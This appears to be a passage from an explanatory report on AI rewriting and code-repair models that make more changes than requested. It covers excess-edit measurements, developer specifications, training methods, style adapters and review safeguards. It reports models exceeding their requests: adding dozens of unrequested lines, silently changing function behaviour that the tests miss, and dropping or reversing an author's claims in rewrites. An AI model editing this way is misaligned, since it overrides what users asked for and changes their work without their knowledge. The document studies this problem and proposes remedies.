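The simplest way to get a more faithful rewrite is to ask the model for one. In van Nuenen's study of personal stories, asking models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average change in style by 32%. But the edit can be less thorough, as Karpo and Chernodub found when they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for minimal corrections.

It is hard to say how many of a model's edits to an essay were unnecessary, because nobody knows exactly how few changes the essay needed. With computer code, researchers can set up cases where they know the fewest changes needed.

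### What a request to preserve did for code

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, took 400 short, working Python functions and added one or two small bugs to each. The smallest repair is to reverse those changes. For half of the functions, this means changing a single token (a name, number or symbol in the code).

In one example, changing one line fixes the bug, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, mostly to handle unusual inputs nobody had mentioned. Both fixes pass the same five tests.

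To measure this kind of excess, the researchers counted the tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into another, and divided by the length of the longer version. Call the result d. The excess is then:

excess = d(broken function, model's repair) − d(broken function, smallest repair)

If a function has 100 tokens, the bug needs one replacement and the model makes 21, the excess is 0.21 − 0.01 = 0.20.

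Each model received two versions of the request, one ending "Fix and complete my function" and the other adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible". Across 50 configurations of leading models, the added instruction reduced the average excess by about a third, from 0.195 to 0.131. The share of functions that passed their tests rose by 2.3 percentage points, so for code the instruction did not reduce correctness on average.

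Zhu and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes a model treat the existing code as evidence of what the programmer wanted. Starting from a nearly correct function is also better than starting from scratch, and rewriting it risks introducing new mistakes. The same is true of prose, but a draft may contain twenty errors, and a cautious model can leave several uncorrected without the result obviously failing.

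The instruction helped most with the models that had been changing the most. It reduced excess editing by one configuration of GPT-5.5 from 0.299 to 0.159, while Claude Opus 4.7 made few unnecessary edits with or without it. Before the instruction, GPT-5.5 repaired 82% of the functions, but its excess editing was more than four times Claude's. Both models have since been superseded.

Using a larger model does not reliably preserve more of the original. Among Qwen models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, larger models generally repaired more functions, but their successful repairs did not get steadily smaller. The excess rose from 0.108 in the second-largest model to 0.127 in the largest. Letting models reason before answering made some of them edit less and others edit more.

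Difficulty doesn't explain the excess either. Among the bugs that caused the most rewriting, models were best at fixing errors in where a list slice begins or ends (87% success), but these also had the largest excess (0.353). Zhu and colleagues think such bugs look like signs of a deeper problem, so the model treats the surrounding code as suspect. A grammatical slip might similarly affect how a model treats the rest of a paragraph, but that would need its own test.

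The measure matched programmers' judgment well. Three programmers compared 100 pairs of working repairs, and when a majority judged one more faithful to the original, that repair had the lower excess 97% of the time. In a separate check of 100 heavily rewritten repairs, a reviewer found unnecessary edits in about 82% of those they could classify. The rest were reasonable alternative fixes, so a large excess isn't always a fault.

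### What developers tell their models

Users seldom write careful instructions, so developers' defaults matter a lot. Anthropic's stated default, described earlier, is that a user who asks for better flow in an essay isn't asking for substantive edits to its content.

In the same January 2026 text, Askell and colleagues distinguish what a person is asking for now from the goal behind the request. In their example, a user who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but not necessarily fix them. Applied to writing, this suggests that a model correcting an essay's grammar should mention that the essay contradicts itself but let the author fix it. They also want Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, as "improve this" often is.

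OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. The first of the new version's five core values is faithfulness to human intent (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). OpenAI also removed most of its detailed style rules so that style depends more on users' preferences, according to a German article, KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

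Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns against both literal obedience and a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". In one example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. GPT can raise that possibility, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has made. By this standard, a model would be wrong to quietly soften the email while fixing its spelling, even if the softer version were wiser.

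Both companies admit that their models fall short of these aims. Askell and colleagues warn in the introduction to the constitution that Claude's behaviour may not always match its ideals. KIberblick quotes OpenAI as saying that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

Test results differ even among one company's models. In the code study, Claude Opus 4.7 had the best balance of correct and restrained repairs among models that answered without reasoning first. But the Claude Haiku model that Abdulhai and colleagues tested reversed a student's reasoning when asked to edit for grammar. Neither study compared models trained with and without the constitution, so the results don't show what it contributed.

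### Training a model to make fewer edits

An instruction has to be repeated with every request, whereas training can make restraint a habit. Zhu and colleagues tried four ways of training a small Qwen model with 4 billion parameters:

1. Show it broken functions with their smallest repairs, and train it to reproduce them.
2. Let it generate eight repairs for each function, and train it to imitate the smallest ones that work.
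3. Generate eight repairs in the same way, and train it to prefer the smallest working repair to the largest.
4. Use reinforcement learning, with a reward for repairs that work and a penalty for unnecessary edits.

They then tested the model on the kinds of bug used in training and on 20 new kinds. They also ran a general coding test, on which the model had scored 32.6% before training.

| Training | Repaired, familiar bugs | Repaired, new kinds of bug | Excess, new kinds | General coding test |
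|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the smallest repair | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Imitate its own smallest repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Prefer smallest to largest | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

The first method did very well on the kinds of bugs the model had trained on but poorly on new ones, because the model had learned to undo particular kinds of damage. The model also lost nearly half of its general coding ability. Its excess editing on new bugs was very low, but that figure covers only the repairs that worked, which were fewer than half. Reinforcement learning worked best overall because the model kept its general coding ability and still made small repairs to unfamiliar bugs.

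The reward for a working repair was 0.1 minus the excess, and a failed repair got −0.2. A working repair with an excess of 0.05 got 0.05, while one with an excess of 0.35 got −0.25, less than a failed repair. Returning the broken function unchanged would also have got −0.2, because it fails its tests. This avoids the do-nothing problem without the minimum amount of change that the reward for Google's RewriteLM required.

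When the researchers dropped the penalty and rewarded only working repairs, the excess on new kinds of bug was 0.189, and the model repaired 73.5% of the functions. The penalty therefore removed most of the unnecessary editing without making the model worse at repairing functions.

The trained model also made smaller edits when fixing real bugs in Java, a language that wasn't part of this training. It changed 35 tokens per repair on average, down from 52. But it fixed only 7.0% of the bugs, compared with 7.4% before training, so it was too weak to be of much use.

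### Why prose is harder than code

In this experiment, tests let a program score thousands of attempts without a human reader, and they ensure that a small edit earns a reward only if it solves the problem. No program can test whether a rewrite of the bus-lane comment still says what the writer meant. An entailment model or an LLM judge could replace the tests, but both make mistakes, and reinforcement learning would push the rewriting model towards errors they don't detect.

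For most writing, the smallest edit that would fix the text is also unknown. A researcher could add grammatical errors to correct sentences and reward a model for reversing them, which is close to what Zhu and colleagues did. This would work for "fix the grammar" but not for "make this flow better", because there is no earlier version of the text that flowed.

A large edit is sometimes appropriate. The code study deliberately left out tasks that call for broad changes, such as reorganising a program. A writing model trained to keep every edit small would be suitable for a spelling check but not for a request like Rewrite B, the formal version of the bus-lane comment, so it would have to learn how much change each request allows.

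Even for code, tests can miss changes in behavior. Zhu and colleagues examined 530 working repairs with an excess of at least 0.5. In 35% of them, the model had changed what the function returned or did to other data, and the tests didn't detect it. In 64%, it had added broad checks and fallbacks. A rewriting model does something similar when it adds qualifications to an opinion piece, which can change the writer's stance.

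The closest comparison from prose is Phi Silica, the small Microsoft model for rewriting slides. Tadimeti and colleagues trained it on about 93,000 rewrites by GPT-5-Chat, which they had set to choose its most likely wording every time. This made the examples cautious. The table shows average scores from 1 to 5:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Similar meaning | 4.75 | 4.92 |
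| Nothing invented | 4.27 | 4.76 |
| Consistent tone | 4.10 | 4.52 |
| Novelty | 3.59 | 2.92 |

Before training, the model expanded "A.A." (Alcoholics Anonymous) to "Al-Anon", a separate organisation for the families of people who drink. After training, it kept the abbreviation. Its rewrites also became less novel, which hardly matters to someone who wants to keep their own words.

GPT-5-Chat also produced these scores, though, so they partly reflect how well Phi Silica learned to write like GPT-5-Chat. And because the training examples all came from one model, Phi Silica could learn to preserve an author's claims but not their voice.

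### Learning an author's style from samples

A person can give the model examples of their earlier writing, most simply by pasting them into the prompt. AuthorMix, whose human ratings were described earlier, uses such examples to adjust the model itself.

Thillainathan and colleagues started with ten authors with more than 2,000 usable passages each. They used a language model to paraphrase every passage into neutral prose, then trained an adapter for each author to turn the neutral version back into the original. An adapter is a small set of extra numbers added to a language model. Each one pushes the model's writing towards one author's style.

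The program needs only 16 short samples from a new author. It picks the adapters of the most similar authors (four in the best version) and searches for a mixture that imitates the new author. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the mixture can differ in each layer. With four adapters and 32 layers, the program learns 128 numbers, which takes about 40 minutes on one graphics processor.

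Some of these numbers are negative, so the program can subtract an author's habits as well as add them. When the researchers allowed only positive numbers, the combined score in the table below fell from 0.34 to 0.01.

The program searches by trial and error, using a reward that combines two scores:

combined score = √(movement towards the author's style × meaning kept)

The first score comes from style embeddings, and the second comes from an entailment model run in both directions. The formula multiplies them, so a rewrite that scores zero on either one scores zero overall.

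The results are averages over 100 pairs of authors, with the combined score calculated for each pair first:

| System | Movement towards style | Meaning kept | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral paraphrase | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.1 with 16 samples in the prompt | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| ASTRAPOP | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| TinyStyler | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| AuthorMix | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.34 |

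AuthorMix imitated style about as well as the specialised systems it was compared with, and kept more of the meaning. GPT-5.1 kept almost as much meaning as AuthorMix but moved the text only half as far toward the target style, which suggests that pasting samples into a prompt is a weak way to convey a style.

The researchers had trained AuthorMix on the same two scores they used to compare the systems, so they repeated the comparison with measures they had not used in training. AuthorMix again scored highest, with 0.50 against 0.45 for the next best system. But on the new style measure, the neutral paraphrases, which imitate nobody, scored 0.21 and AuthorMix scored 0.35, so much of its score is what any rewrite would get. The researchers also chose how many adapters to mix based on the score they reported, which may have slightly inflated AuthorMix's results.

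A system with a good average score can still lose content in individual rewrites, as one of AuthorMix's published examples shows. In the source, a man says "I will" and leaves at once through a gate. One of AuthorMix's five versions begins "He replied, then swiftly exited through a gate" and omits what he said. The researchers acknowledge that the system tends to drop clauses from long sentences.

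AuthorMix imitates other people's styles, but Thillainathan and colleagues note that in practice the source and the samples could come from the same person. The reward would then need to change, because it is given for moving towards the author's style, and a draft already in that style can't move any closer. A better reward would penalise movement away from the author's style and give separate credit for improvement, which AuthorMix doesn't measure.

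The choice of samples would matter too. If someone supplied old work emails, the model might make their letter to a friend sound like a work email. If the samples contained the writer's usual spelling mistakes, the model would have to work out which habits to imitate and which to correct.

### Limiting where the model can edit

None of the methods so far guarantees that any particular word will be kept, but ordinary software can guarantee it for everything outside a passage the author marks. The program gives the model the whole text for context, then replaces only the marked passage with the new version and discards any other changes the model made.

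The guarantee keeps the words outside the mark the same, but their meaning can still change. If a model changes "I'm not sure" to "I'm sure" in a marked clause, the untouched "but" that follows no longer makes sense. Marking also rules out improvements that involve the whole text, such as moving the conclusion to the start or removing a point that appears twice. Marking is more useful to a writer who knows which sentence is the problem than to one who only feels that the essay drags.

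### Checks that reject a rewrite

A program can also check each rewrite and withhold it if something seems to be missing. What this protects depends on the check; the similarity check that Frias audited, for example, protected very little.

A better check can still miss omissions and reject complete rewrites. Fox and colleagues tried two methods for finding omissions in clinical notes, and the better one caught 36.9% of the incomplete notes and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. If a check on rewrites performed equally well, and 50 of every 1,000 rewrites left something out, it would catch about 18 of those 50. It would also reject about 59 of the 950 complete rewrites, so roughly three-quarters of the rewrites it rejected would be complete.

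When a rewrite is rejected, the program can return the source, which is safe but loses the improvement, or ask the model to try again, which gives a bad rewrite more chances to pass. If a model dropped something from every version of a difficult paragraph and the check had a 36.9% chance of catching each one, the chance that one would pass within three attempts would be 1 − 0.369³, or 95%. A limit of one or two attempts is safer.

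A program could supplement these checks with simple rules that compare the numbers, names and negations in the original and the rewrite, along with a list of phrases such as "perhaps" and "for now". It would flag Rewrite C, which deletes "not". It would also flag Rewrite B for harmlessly changing "for now" to "for the present". Such false alarms may be acceptable if the program shows the author the difference instead of rejecting the rewrite.

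### Suggestions the author accepts or rejects

Many word processors can show a rewrite as tracked changes. The program compares the rewrite with the original, splits the differences into separate edits and lets the author accept or reject each one. In principle, this preserves whatever the author cares about, because nothing changes without their consent.

In practice, it depends on how many edits there are. Rewrite C appears as one crossed-out word, which the writer could hardly miss. Rewrite B appears as many crossed-out and inserted words mixed together, and the writer would probably read the new sentence as a whole and accept or reject all of it. Accepting only some of the edits can also produce a sentence that neither the writer nor the model wrote, such as "so I'd therefore keep it".

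Making fewer unnecessary edits should therefore make review more effective. In the code study, when at least two of the three programmers found one of two repairs easier to review, it was the one with fewer excess edits 95% of the time. However, this doesn't show that they caught more mistakes in it.

For prose, a study by Baumler and colleagues gives reason for caution. Participants edited AI drafts to sound like themselves but left most of the less well-known signs of AI writing in place. However, they were editing whole drafts rather than reviewing lists of suggestions, and they were looking for wording that didn't sound like them rather than for false claims. To measure what authors miss, a researcher could hide a few altered claims among harmless suggestions for the authors' own drafts and count how many of the altered claims they accept. A second group of authors would read the same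 rewrites with the changes unmarked.

Ptacek and Ptacek (2026), in *How To Write With An LLM*, recommend a much stricter division of labour. The author writes the piece and asks a model to find flaws, but follows the rule "You may not use a single word an LLM suggests to you." They argue that models are so good at producing pleasing phrases that authors can't reliably tell which ones will sound wrong to readers.

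This advice comes from practice, not from an experiment. It should protect an author's wording well, but it loses nearly all the time that a rewriting model saves. Taken literally, it would also stop the bus-lane writer from accepting "helps". It doesn't protect the author's stance, because someone told that their argument is one-sided may tone it down in their own words.

### The bus-lane comment, step by step

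These methods can be combined. The writer of the bus-lane comment marks the first clause, "I'm not sure the new bus lane help everyone", and asks for a grammar correction that keeps everything else. Three safeguards then apply:

1. The program discards any change outside the marked clause.
2. A second model lists the claims in the source, including how firmly the writer makes them, and looks for each one in the rewrite. It then does the same in the other direction to find additions.
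3. The writer sees each remaining edit within the full sentence and decides whether to accept it.

Here is how four possible edits might fare:

| Edit | Limit | Claim check | Writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "my mum" becomes "my mother" | blocked | not needed | not needed |
| "I'm not sure" becomes "I'm sure" | allowed | probably blocked | would probably reject it |
| "I'm not sure" becomes "I'm not convinced" | allowed | could pass | might accept it |
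| "help" becomes "helps" | allowed | passes | would probably accept it |

The third edit is the most worrying. Someone who isn't convinced sounds more sceptical than someone who isn't sure, so a councillor might place the comment a little closer to the objections. But the two phrases are similar enough that the second model could treat them as the same claim, and the writer could accept the new one because it reads well.

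Even "helps" may be wrong. The writer could have left out "will" and been doubting whether the lane will eventually help everyone, not whether it does now. The claim check can't settle this because the source is unclear. If the missing "s" is part of the writer's dialect, they may still accept the correction because they assume the software is right.

The process also misses some improvements. Rewrite A added a comma before "so", but the writer hadn't marked that part of the comment, so the comma stays missing. If the writer had marked the whole comment, the model could have added the comma, but it could also have deleted "for now", and judges are poor at noticing deletions.

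Adding safeguards helps less if they miss the same errors. Suppose the claim check misses 50% of reversed claims and the writer misses 20%. If these failures were unrelated, only 10% of reversals would get past both. But a reversal subtle enough for the writer to miss may well be one the check misses too. If the check missed every reversal that the writer missed, 20% would get through, as many as with no check. The rate would also be 20% if the failures were unrelated but a "meaning checked" label made the writer careless enough to miss 40% of reversals instead of 20%.
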